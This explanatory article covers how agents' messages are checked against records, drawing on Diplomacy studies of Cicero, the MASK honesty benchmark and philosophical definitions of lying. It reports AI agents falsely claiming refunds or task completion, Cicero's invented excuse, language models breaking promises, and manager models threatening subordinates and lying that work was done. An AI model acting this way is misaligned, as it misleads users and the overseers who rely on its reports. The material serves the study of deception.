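# Grounding agents' messages in the state of the world

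## How a message can be compared with the world

Grounding an agent's messages in the state of the world means tying what the agent says to facts that someone can check without taking the agent's word for them. An agent here is any speaker that can also act, such as a person playing a board game, a robot, or a language model with access to tools like a payment system or a customer database. The subject draws on the philosophy of language, dialogue research and robotics, and more recently on tests of language-model agents that carry out tasks and then report on them. The difficulty in all of these fields is that an agent can describe an action without performing it, or perform it without describing it.

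A reader who sees only a customer-service agent's message, "your refund has been processed," cannot tell whether the money was sent. Similarly, when a player of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and war, promises to support an ally's attack, a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the support will come.

### A refund message

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded 686 dollars to the customer's card. The airline's database had no record of this. Advani calls this false success, which occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the final state of the environment contradicts the claim.

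The same sentence can be true on one occasion and false on another, so reading a reply more closely would not show whether it is true. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, took correct runs by a scripted agent and introduced a single fault into copies of them, mostly without changing the final reply. In 75 of the altered runs, the agent refunded the full order total, but the reply still stated the amount that the policy authorised, exactly as it had in the correct run. Because Mohammadi created these mismatches deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often working agents make this error. A separate agent that wrote its own replies stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund messages.

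In other runs, the scripted agent skipped the required eligibility check and then refunded the right amount. After such a run, the database is correct and the message "Your refund has been processed" is true. Only the log of the agent's tool calls could show that the message "I checked your eligibility" was false. Messages can therefore be checked against two kinds of evidence, the world state and the action record. The world state is the set of facts about the environment at a given time, such as the contents of a database or the positions on a game board. The action record is the log of what an agent did, kept independently of what it said.

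A database can also hold other people's messages. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket with a customer's comment that a staff member had promised a discount and a full refund. The comment is part of the recorded state, but it proves only that the customer wrote it.

### A promise in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War: England, Germany, Russia, Turkey, Italy, France and Austria (Renegade Game Studios, *The Rules of Diplomacy*, 2023). Thirty-four provinces on the map are supply centres. A power has one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and wins if it controls 18.

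Players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may talk privately in small groups and say anything they wish, and no agreement binds them, even a written one. Each player then secretly writes an order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at once, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally has kept their word. A legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake. Renegade Game Studios reminds players in its quick-start rules that lying during negotiations is part of the game.

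A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province, so a unit needs support to push out another lone unit. The supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to that of the attacker, which may belong to a different player. Two units against one succeed. The support order must name the move that the other unit actually makes. If an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich into Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support fails.

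The example used in the rest of this discussion comes from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of Cicero, Meta's AI system that plays Diplomacy. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea bordering both Norway and Sweden. England suggests that Germany move into Sweden and adds, "I will support you there." Germany agrees. When the players reveal their orders, Germany has ordered its fleet to attack Norway instead.

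### Reports, commitments and requests

To make the comparison exact, let m(i→j) be a message from speaker i to hearer j, and let s be the world state when i sends it. P(i) is the set of actions i planned before the talks, and F(i) is the set i finally took. In Diplomacy, s is the board and F(i) is the list of orders i reveals. For a customer-service agent, s is the database and F(i) is the agent's sequence of tool calls.

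A report is a message about how things are or what someone has done, and it can be compared with s or with the action record up to that moment. A commitment is a message about what the speaker will do. The action lies in the future, so s can't confirm it, and the comparison has to wait for F(i), the speaker's later actions. Agreeing to a proposal is also a commitment, so Germany's "yes" has the same content as "I will move my fleet to Sweden." In a request, the speaker asks the hearer to act. The relevant record is F(j), the hearer's actions, which is compared with what the hearer would otherwise have done.

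One message often mixes reports, requests and forecasts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GPT-5.5, acting as a support agent, told a customer that it could not honestly say the refund had gone through, because the system had blocked the attempt. The tool's output supports that report. The agent then asked the customer to request a manual review of the return, and added that the refund "should" follow once someone had corrected the order's eligibility flag. The evaluation classed the reply as deceptive because of this forecast, since the tool had twice returned that the order was not eligible and nothing suggested that a reclassification would guarantee a refund. That verdict is debatable, because the agent may have believed its forecast even though it had no good grounds for it.

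These three kinds of message correspond to three of the five classes of speech act that the philosopher John Searle proposed in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). Speech acts are the things people do in speaking, such as stating, promising and ordering. Searle sorts them by their purpose, by the state of mind they express and by what he calls direction of fit.

| Kind of message | Searle's class | State of mind it expresses | Direction of fit | What to compare it with |
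|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Representative | Belief | Words to world | World state or action record at the time |
| Commitment | Commissive | Intention | World to words | The speaker's later actions |
| Request | Directive | Want | World to words | The hearer's later actions, against what the hearer would otherwise have done |

### Direction of fit

Searle explains the idea with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical, but they serve different purposes. Suppose both lists include "bacon" and the man has put pork chops in his basket. The detective can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops," but the shopper has to change what is in the basket, a contrast that Thompson (1998) summarises in *Intention*.

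A report works like the detective's list. If the agent writes "your refund has been processed" and no refund exists, the message is wrong and the agent ought to withdraw it. Issuing the refund at once would help the customer, but it would not make the earlier message true, because that message was about a refund already made. A commitment works like the shopper's list. If Germany promises Sweden and attacks Norway, the fault is in what Germany did, and editing the chat log would not correct it.

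An automated check can find a mismatch between a message and a record without identifying what kind of message it is, but it then cannot determine what went wrong, or even which record it should have used.

In another of Searle's classes, declarations, saying something makes it true. "You're fired" ends a job when the right person says it. Declarations about anything other than language itself normally need an institution, such as a company or a court, and a speaker with the right position in it. The refund message only reports that the payment tool moved the money, though it can look like a declaration because it sounds official and comes from the company. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* contains a case close to the border between reports and declarations. A customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, which would need approval from Finance. No such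 approval exists, and the agent has no authority to create one by announcing it.

### England, Germany and Sweden

People often run together several questions about a message under the word "honest." The exchange between England and Germany separates them.

Take promise-keeping first, since the orders settle it. Wongkamjan and colleagues define a broken commitment as an action a that speaker i commits to and that is missing from i's final orders:

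a ∉ F(i)

Germany broke its commitment to move from the Skagerrak to Sweden, because that move is not among its orders. England kept its own commitment if it ordered the fleet in Norway to support the move, even though the support had no effect without the move. Checking this requires the orders, because the board can look the same whether or not Germany kept its word. If no other unit supports the German attack, it fails against an English fleet of equal strength, and both fleets stay where they were. They would also have stayed there if Germany had attempted the promised move and met an equally strong force in Sweden.

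The definition does not consider why a player broke a commitment, and the order sheet looks the same whether the cause was a mistake or a betrayal. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that a broken commitment may be an honest mistake, but that a player may also claim to have mistyped the order to cover up a betrayal.

Truthfulness is agreement between a statement and the facts, so it applies only to messages that report something. Suppose Germany tells England that no Russian fleet can reach Sweden this turn. If Russia has a fleet in the Gulf of Bothnia, which borders Sweden, anyone who looks at the board can see that the statement is false.

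A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes. If Germany overlooked the Russian fleet, its statement was false but honest. The statement would have been true but dishonest if Germany had misread the map, believed a Russian fleet was within reach, and denied it. A promise is honest if the speaker intends to keep it, so Germany's agreement was honest if Germany meant to go to Sweden when it agreed. P(Germany), the plan from before the talks, does not show whether it did, because Germany may have changed its mind during the talks.

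Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief in the hearer. If Germany agreed so that England would spend its fleet's turn on a useless support order, Germany deceived England. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some of the best players deliberately deceive others without saying anything untrue. For example, Germany might have praised the plan and let England conclude that Germany agreed to it.

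They use "deception" even more broadly. In their example, Germany agrees in good faith, then sends its fleet to Denmark to defend against France and does not tell England. They count this as deception because England is left acting on a false belief. That seems too broad, since anyone who forgets to send an update would also count as deceiving. "Broken commitment" describes the case without guessing what Germany meant.

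Persuasion is a change in the hearer's belief or action that the message caused. For actions, Wongkamjan and colleagues count a suggestion a from i to j as persuasive when

a ∈ F(j) and a ∉ P(j)

that is, when j's final orders contain the suggested move and j's plan from before the talks did not. If Germany had planned to sail to the North Sea and went to Sweden after England's message, England persuaded Germany. If Germany had planned on Sweden all along, England got what it asked for and changed nothing. In the version where Germany attacks Norway, England's request failed, however sincere the offer behind it. The formula is a stand-in for the causal claim, though, since France may have talked Germany into Sweden in the same ten minutes.

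### What to check against

"Grounding" has three established uses in this area. It can mean linking a message to the world state, as in checking a refund message against the database. In the study of dialogue, it means speakers reaching a shared understanding. In robotics and the philosophy of mind, it means giving symbols meaning through perception and action.

Researchers disagree about what a message should be checked against. The obvious records to check seem to be the database and payment log for "your refund has been processed," and the order sheet for Germany's promise. But these records don't show what a speaker believed or intended. Some researchers accept that limit and judge messages by recorded states and actions alone. Others consider the speaker's beliefs, or what the speaker stood to gain by being believed. Researchers who study dialogue or robots first ask whether speaker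 and hearer understood the words in the same way, or whether the words referred to anything the agent could perceive or do.

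## Judging messages by the recorded state and the speaker's actions

The most direct approach is to judge a message using only the recorded states and actions, ignoring the speaker's beliefs and intentions.

### One sentence in two states

Suppose an agent tells two customers "your refund has been processed," but the payment log contains a refund for only one of them. Someone who reads only the messages must judge both the same way, because the words are the same, and will be wrong about one of them.

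Let v(m, s) be the truth value of message m in state s, and let g(m) be the verdict of a judge who sees only m. If v(m, s₁) ≠ v(m, s₂), then g(m) is wrong in either s₁ or s₂. If m is true with probability p, the judge does best by always giving the more likely verdict, and is then right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is no better than chance when p = 1/2.

*A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) applies the same argument to a dataset that tests whether programs can match language to images. Each sentence comes with four pairs of photographs. For example, "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction" is true of one pair and false of another. A program that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for all four pairs, so it must get some wrong.

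Whether a promise is kept depends on what the speaker does afterward. Two games could have the same chat and the same board when England writes "I will support you there," and England could still order the support in only one of them.

The argument proves only that the words alone are not enough to judge a message. The record may not be enough either, since a judge still has to work out which province "there" refers to. The argument also doesn't rule out that liars tend to word things differently, which would give a reader some clues.

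### Leaving motives out

Checking the record also means the judge doesn't have to guess at motives. Two people who disagree about Germany's character can still agree on whether its order sheet contains the move to Sweden.

*StateAct* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer for its user, applies this idea strictly. When the agent declares a task finished, a separate checker starts with only the user's instruction and access to the machine, where it can read files and application data but not edit them. It never receives the agent's messages, plan or reasons for thinking the work is done, so a plausible account cannot influence the result. If the checker finds something missing, the agent has to fix it, up to three times.

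A broken promise can also do damage no matter why it was broken. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, had programs play a version of Diplomacy in which they agreed on formal contracts about the coming turn. One program, the Simple Deviator, agreed to contracts and then chose its orders as if the contracts did not exist. It did not plot against anyone, but it still won more often than programs that kept every contract.

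The researchers then built programs that retaliate. After each turn, such a program compared its partner's move with the contract. If the partner had violated the contract, whether deliberately or by forgetting it, the program spent the rest of the game trying to lower the partner's chances as well as raise its own. When most of the players retaliated, the Simple Deviator won less often than programs that kept their contracts.

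### Two measures

Wongkamjan and colleagues' tests for natural conversation need only lists of orders. The test for a broken commitment is a ∉ F(i), and the test for persuasion is a ∈ F(j) with a ∉ P(j). Each gives a score of 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the exchange between England and Germany, a is the move from the Skagerrak to Sweden in both tests, because England suggested it and Germany agreed to it.

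| Germany's plan before the talks | Germany's final order | Did Germany break its commitment? | Did England persuade Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | Sweden | 0 | 0 |
| North Sea | Norway, against England | 1 | 0 |
| Sweden | Denmark, against France | 1 | 0 |

Whenever Germany breaks this promise, England has also failed to persuade Germany. The attack on Norway and the defensive move to Denmark get the same scores, although England would hardly see them as equivalent.

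### Twenty-four games against Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues used these measures to compare people with Cicero. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and Cicero played the remaining powers. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Games typically ended after 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes of talks. The players knew Cicero was playing and guessed which of their opponents were Cicero.

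Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers logged the planned moves from which Cicero generates its messages. The human players also marked every message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as a truth or a lie. The 24 games produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero sent 20,270 and people sent 7,395.

The practice of having players mark their own lies comes from *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), in which Peskov and colleagues studied games without Cicero. They told players that someone who lies typically says what they know to be false in order to deceive the listener. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues counted 17,289 messages in twelve of those games, of which players had marked 842, or about 5%, as lies. A judge who called every message honest would therefore have been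 right about 95% of the time without catching any lies. For the games with Cicero, the researchers loosened the definition so that players could also mark broken commitments, hedging about an alliance, and anything else they felt was deceptive.

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, as a share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages the recipient took for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
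| Human to human | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% | No marks from Cicero |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% | No marks from Cicero |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The percentages make the evidence on deception look stronger than it is. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people about 107, and many messages contain no promise, so a player who sends more messages can have a lower rate of deception without breaking fewer promises. The counts in the table come to about 1.3 broken commitments per seat per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The software that extracted promises from the chat was also wrong about half the time when it flagged one as broken.

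The result for persuasion is firmer, because the software was more accurate there and the gap between humans and Cicero is wide. Both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but when the listener was a person, human speakers succeeded about twice as often. Players became fairly good at spotting Cicero over the course of a game, so they may have ignored its suggestions because they came from a machine rather than because humans argued better.

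### Broken promises per promise made

Dividing by the number of promises instead of messages gives much higher rates. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play the game. For four of the models, one copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in eight games and another checked them against the next set of orders. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's, since most of Cicero's messages may have contained no promise. They are also rough, because several GPT-4o judges agreed only moderately when the researchers compared them on 50 messages.

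The models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models partly understood which promises would limit their options. But mistakes in writing orders could also explain part of the pattern. They report that models without special training seldom ordered support moves and often got them wrong when they did. If a model makes repeated errors in an order, the software substitutes a hold. A model that tried to support its ally but wrote the order incorrectly would then appear to have betrayed it, while a promise to stay neutral is easy to keep by accident.

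### What the players suspected

Players' marks on incoming messages are good evidence for relying on records, because the players judged the messages so badly without them. They marked as lies 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero and 162 of the 2,276 they received from other people. They were about twice as likely to mark a message as a lie if it came from Cicero, even though Cicero broke commitments to them in a smaller share of its messages than people did.

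Human players marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients caught 5 of them. The recipients also suspected 157 messages that the senders had not marked as lies. In a sample of messages from four games, experts agreed with only 5 of the 289 suspicions that players had recorded.

People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues give this as 3.7% of all human messages, against 0.6% for lies to other people. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so by their own account people lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Yet their orders show that they broke commitments to Cicero slightly less often, so the two measures evidently capture different behaviour.

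### When Cicero talks to itself

The records can also show whether talking affected a game's outcome. Wongkamjan and colleagues had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In every game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three used Cicero's normal English in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent messages drawn at random from old games, matching the two powers and the year but not the board position.

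The researchers then estimated how much the choice of power and the type of message each affected the final number of supply centres. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The most useful type of message, which was limited to game actions, added 0.2 centres compared with random chatter (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), so its effect may have been zero. The estimated effect of playing France was 14 times as large.

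In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a news article for the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, Lee quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, on Cicero's messages: "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." This is compatible with Cicero's low rate of broken commitments, because a message without a definite promise leaves no commitment to break. The self-play games reveal less about how Cicero's messages affect people, because copies of Cicero took up only 7% of each other's suggestions, so even good suggestions had little chance to change a game.

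### Changes of plan

The most obvious objection to the measure of broken commitments is that it counts a change of mind, such as Germany's defensive move to Denmark, as a betrayal.

Such changes seem to have happened in the games. A French player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. An English player marked "Yeah I am holding London" as true and then sent the army to Edinburgh. Experts hand-labelled a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people and classed 16 as lies. The senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies, along with 72 other messages that the experts had not classed as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues read the mismatch as a sign that players are sometimes honest when they write and later decide to break their word.

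They concede that a speaker who changes plans without saying so may not intend to deceive, but they still count the change as deception because of its effect on the listener. The success of the forgetful Simple Deviator shows that such changes can do real harm, but not that they should be called deception.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, treats making a commitment sincerely and keeping it as separate requirements, and argues that Cicero failed both. One of its examples is a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep. Cicero's final orders show whether it kept a commitment, but not whether it made the commitment sincerely.

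Describing the speaker's promise better can sometimes help, without any appeal to motives. Kramár and colleagues define a contract as a set R(i) of the actions that player i may still take, and a violation as any action outside that set. If R(i) contains a single action, this is the same test as for a broken commitment. But R(i) can be much larger. Their "peace" contract allows a player to do anything except move into a province the partner occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the partner owns, or help someone else do so. If Germany had promised England peace, the attack on Norway would have been a violation, but the move to Denmark would not, provided England neither occupied nor owned Denmark. Under the narrower promise to go to Sweden, both moves are violations.

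Another remedy is to record agents' plans as well. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language-model agents play six simple games over ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce, then made its announcement, and then acted. A broken announcement counted as premeditated if it already differed from the planned action. When GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each member is tempted to order the expensive meal, it broke 96.7% of its announcements, nearly always by prior plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were premeditated. In the rest, the announcement had matched the plan, but the agent did something else after hearing the others. Comparing only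 announcements with actions would not have distinguished these cases. The researchers caution that a written plan is also text the model generated and may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

The Diner's Dilemma also shows that a broken commitment need not hurt anyone, so the rate of broken commitments is not enough to measure harm. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements, about as many as GPT-5.2, but they did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Each earned an average of 2.99 points, close to the 3 that everyone gets when all order the cheap meal. The copies of GPT-5.2 all ordered the expensive meal and got 2 each.

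An earlier experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), relies even more on comparing words with actions. It defines a lie as any action that differs from the agent's public announcement. By this definition, nine models lied in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. This allows a fair comparison of how readily models depart from a stated action, but the departures are hard to call lies because the models had not chosen to announce anything. In most cases, the models' written reasoning also showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

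### Deception without a broken promise

A player can deceive without promising any particular move. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the human playing Italy, who replied "Of course!" but did not mean it. No order corresponds to being someone's ally, so the test for broken commitments had no promised order to compare with Italy's actual orders. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, people often lie about alliances.

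The lies from the earlier games without Cicero give some idea of how much this leaves out. *Should I Trust You?* sorted the 842 lies by keyword and found that only 286 were about moves. The largest group, with 459, was "other," and smaller groups covered feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information. The sorting was crude, but it suggests that a method limited to moves would miss about two thirds of the lies that players admitted to. The paper's new lie detector has the same limit because it relies on the moves players propose to each other. It missed 61 lies in the researchers' test, and in 41 of those they could find no proposed move for it to work on.

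True statements are even harder to judge, since a speaker can mislead someone without saying anything that the record contradicts. Measuring deception in full would mean estimating what England believed before and after Germany's message. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore measured only broken commitments and lies that players marked themselves, and left broader deception to future work. They hold that nobody can capture all deception, because it depends on a person's internal state, but that it is worth capturing as much as possible. This is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that a speaker who breaks few commitments is honest.

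### Missing and unreliable records

Diplomacy is close to ideal for this approach because every player writes down every order, the rules limit what an order can be, and everyone sees the result. Wongkamjan and colleagues chose a board game because, they argue, a restricted set of actions makes it feasible to measure persuasion and deception. They still had to ask the human players to list their plans, which would otherwise have gone unrecorded, leaving nothing to measure persuasion against.

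Outside a game, the agent may also be able to write to the record. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks involving email, payments and shopping, an agent that finishes a task writes "success" or "fail" into a database. That entry is part of the world state, but it is still only the agent's claim, so Advani compares it with separate tests of what changed in the apps. The checker in *StateAct* guards against a similar problem. It must find the file or database that the user's instruction refers to, and it rejects evidence that exists only in some other file the agent created.

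Often a relevant record exists but the listener can't see it. During one game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When asked about its absence, Cicero told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, which *AI Deception* calls a bald-faced lie. The board and order sheets contained no evidence of the lie, and only Cicero's operators had access to the server log, which could have exposed it.

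## Judging messages by what the speaker believes

Checking a message against a database or an order sheet can prove that it was false, but not that the speaker knew it was false. Suppose two support agents each write "your refund has been processed," and neither customer gets any money. One agent had received a success message from a faulty payment tool. The other had received a refusal and announced the refund anyway. Both messages are false, but only the second agent lied. The two cases also need different fixes, since repairing the tool would correct the first agent's mistake but wouldn't stop the second from lying.

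A statement meant to deceive can turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the comrade is with his cousins, so he tells the guards to look in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. Anyone who checked only the facts would conclude that Ibbieta had told the truth.

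### Four combinations

A message can be true or false, and the speaker can believe or disbelieve it. For "your refund has been processed," the combinations are:

| | The agent believes it | The agent disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The payment tool returns "success," and the refund is in the database. | The tool returns an error although the refund went through. The agent thinks the refund failed and announces it anyway. |
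| **False** | The tool returns "success," but no refund reached the database. | The tool refuses the refund, and the agent announces it anyway. |

Checking the world state separates the rows of the table, and checking belief separates the columns.

Language models have sent false messages that they apparently didn't believe. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), a manager model had a subordinate model that refused to complete a task. As managers, Grok and Gemini models threatened the subordinate and then lied that the task was complete, while Anthropic's models did neither. A sincere mistake seems unlikely because the manager had just dealt with the refusal.

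The table doesn't cover an agent that has no belief either way, such as one that announces a refund without having called the payment tool.

### What makes a statement a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists 17 definitions of lying. All of them require that the speaker believe the statement is false, or at least not believe it is true. Only two, both from the philosopher Thomas Carson, also require that the statement be false. Philosophers disagree mainly about what other conditions a lie must meet.

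In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define a lie as an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false or not true. A speaker asserts p by stating it under conditions that the speaker thinks justify the hearer in believing both that the speaker accepts p and that the speaker intends to convey this. If Germany can see a Russian fleet next to Sweden and tells England there is none, Germany misleads England about the fleet by first misleading England about what Germany believes. Chisholm and Feehan call lying "essentially a breach of faith" because the liar asks the hearer to rely on the liar's word.

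Under this definition, a speaker cannot lie to someone who they believe has no grounds to trust them. Chisholm and Feehan accept that a robbery victim who falsely tells the thief "I have no money" is therefore not lying. Carson objects that a notorious liar could then never lie to people who know his reputation. Diplomacy is a hard case because players know from the rules to expect lies. Germany could still lie to England if the two had cooperated for several turns and Germany knew that England had come to trust it with good reason.

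Philosophers also disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. Carson's counterexample is a frightened witness who gives false testimony without expecting anyone in court to believe it. Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, replies that many such cases involve an indirect intention to deceive.

Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed, and it doesn't require the speaker to say anything they disbelieve. Chisholm and Feehan define it broadly enough to include unintentionally letting someone keep a false belief. By that standard, Germany deceives England when it changes its plans in good faith and fails to mention the change. Wongkamjan and colleagues' broad use of the word therefore has a precedent, though many other philosophers reserve "deceive" for intentional acts.

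### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) apply the terms "truthful" and "honest" to whole AI systems. A system counts as truthful or honest only if every statement it makes does. They call a system "undeluded" if all its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, so a system that states a falsehood either contradicted its own beliefs or has a false belief. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that has no beliefs and never says anything meets all three definitions, so a test of honesty also has to consider how often a system answers.

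### A formal definition of deception

Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023) define deception for agents in a game. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, under which agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

They illustrate it with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets two points if the target doesn't attack, and a further point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets one point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks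 only if the signaller retreats.

Suppose the signaller is weak. It defends, and the target holds back. Let φ be "the signaller is strong."

To apply the second condition, Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false. The target would have attacked a signaller it knew to be weak, so it falsely believes that this one is strong.

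The test for intention is also counterfactual. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would do better to retreat, which would earn it three points, than to defend, which would earn it two. It defends only because defending affects the target's decision, so the first condition holds.

The third condition holds because the signaller would defend regardless of what it had observed about itself, so it does not count as believing that it is strong. By the same test, it does not believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed that it is. The definition works here only because it requires that S not believe φ, rather than that S believe φ is false.

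A remark that misleads someone by accident does not meet the first condition, a failed attempt to deceive does not meet the second, and a sincere mistake does not meet the third. Ibbieta's attempt failed, so he did not deceive the guards about where his comrade was.

Sahbane and colleagues checked these conditions by computer for every possible starting position in two tiny games. When they rejected deceptive strategies during training, the agent learned the best honest strategy in both games. They concede that checking every case may be infeasible in larger games. It is certainly infeasible for a language model in open conversation, because nobody can list everything the model might have observed, so researchers usually ask the model what it believes.

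### Asking a model what it believes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Each of their 1,500 test items has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

To find the model's belief B, they ask it about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

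A separate conversation gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to continue a draft that contains a falsehood or a challenge to stand by a false answer it gave earlier. This produces the pressured statement S.

A second language model then identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares these answers. If the model's statement under pressure (S) differs from its belief (B), the response is a lie. If the model avoids committing to an answer, the response is evasive. Accuracy is measured separately by comparing B with the correct answer, so a model that believes the poverty rate was 4% and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

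The benchmark does not test whether the model intended to deceive in each case. Instead, the researchers chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone. Four of the models they tested show the range of results:

| Model | Lies | Explicitly honest answers | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
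| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of all the models tested, but it also gave the fewest honest answers. In most cases it evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. Its score on the benchmark's main honesty measure, 1 − P(lie), is still 86.9%, compared with 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The silent system that counts as perfectly honest is a more extreme case of the same problem.

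The best-known finding also depends on how honesty is scored. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The negative correlation weakened when they left out items on which a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted even one lie as a failure. The results are good evidence that larger models did not become more honest, but weaker evidence that they became less honest.

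### Later scores

Scores have since risen sharply. The top honesty score on Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished items, had reached 96.1% by September 2025. A later version, Scale Labs' *MASK*, has a top score of 96.3%, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3% when it reasons before answering. GPT-4.5 Preview scores 56.9%, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 44.5%. These scores still count evasions and missing beliefs as honest, and Scale Labs reports that these make up about 25 to 35% of responses. A model that scores 95% may therefore state its belief openly only 60 to 70% of the time.

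Reasoning before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.1%, but o3-mini scored slightly lower at its high reasoning setting than at its low one.

The link between size and dishonesty is also weaker among newer models. *Smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models' honesty scores with their results on tests of ability. The correlation was 0.52 for the reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 0.47 for LiveBench, a broad test of ability. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it was 0.15, which is not clearly different from zero. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most fit the earlier trend, in which honesty falls as training compute rises, but two were much more honest than the trend predicts and were also among the most accurate. In the *Code World Model Preparedness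 Report* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% on a stricter version of the honesty score, while the other models scored around 45%. These large differences suggest that how developers train a model affects its honesty more than its size does.

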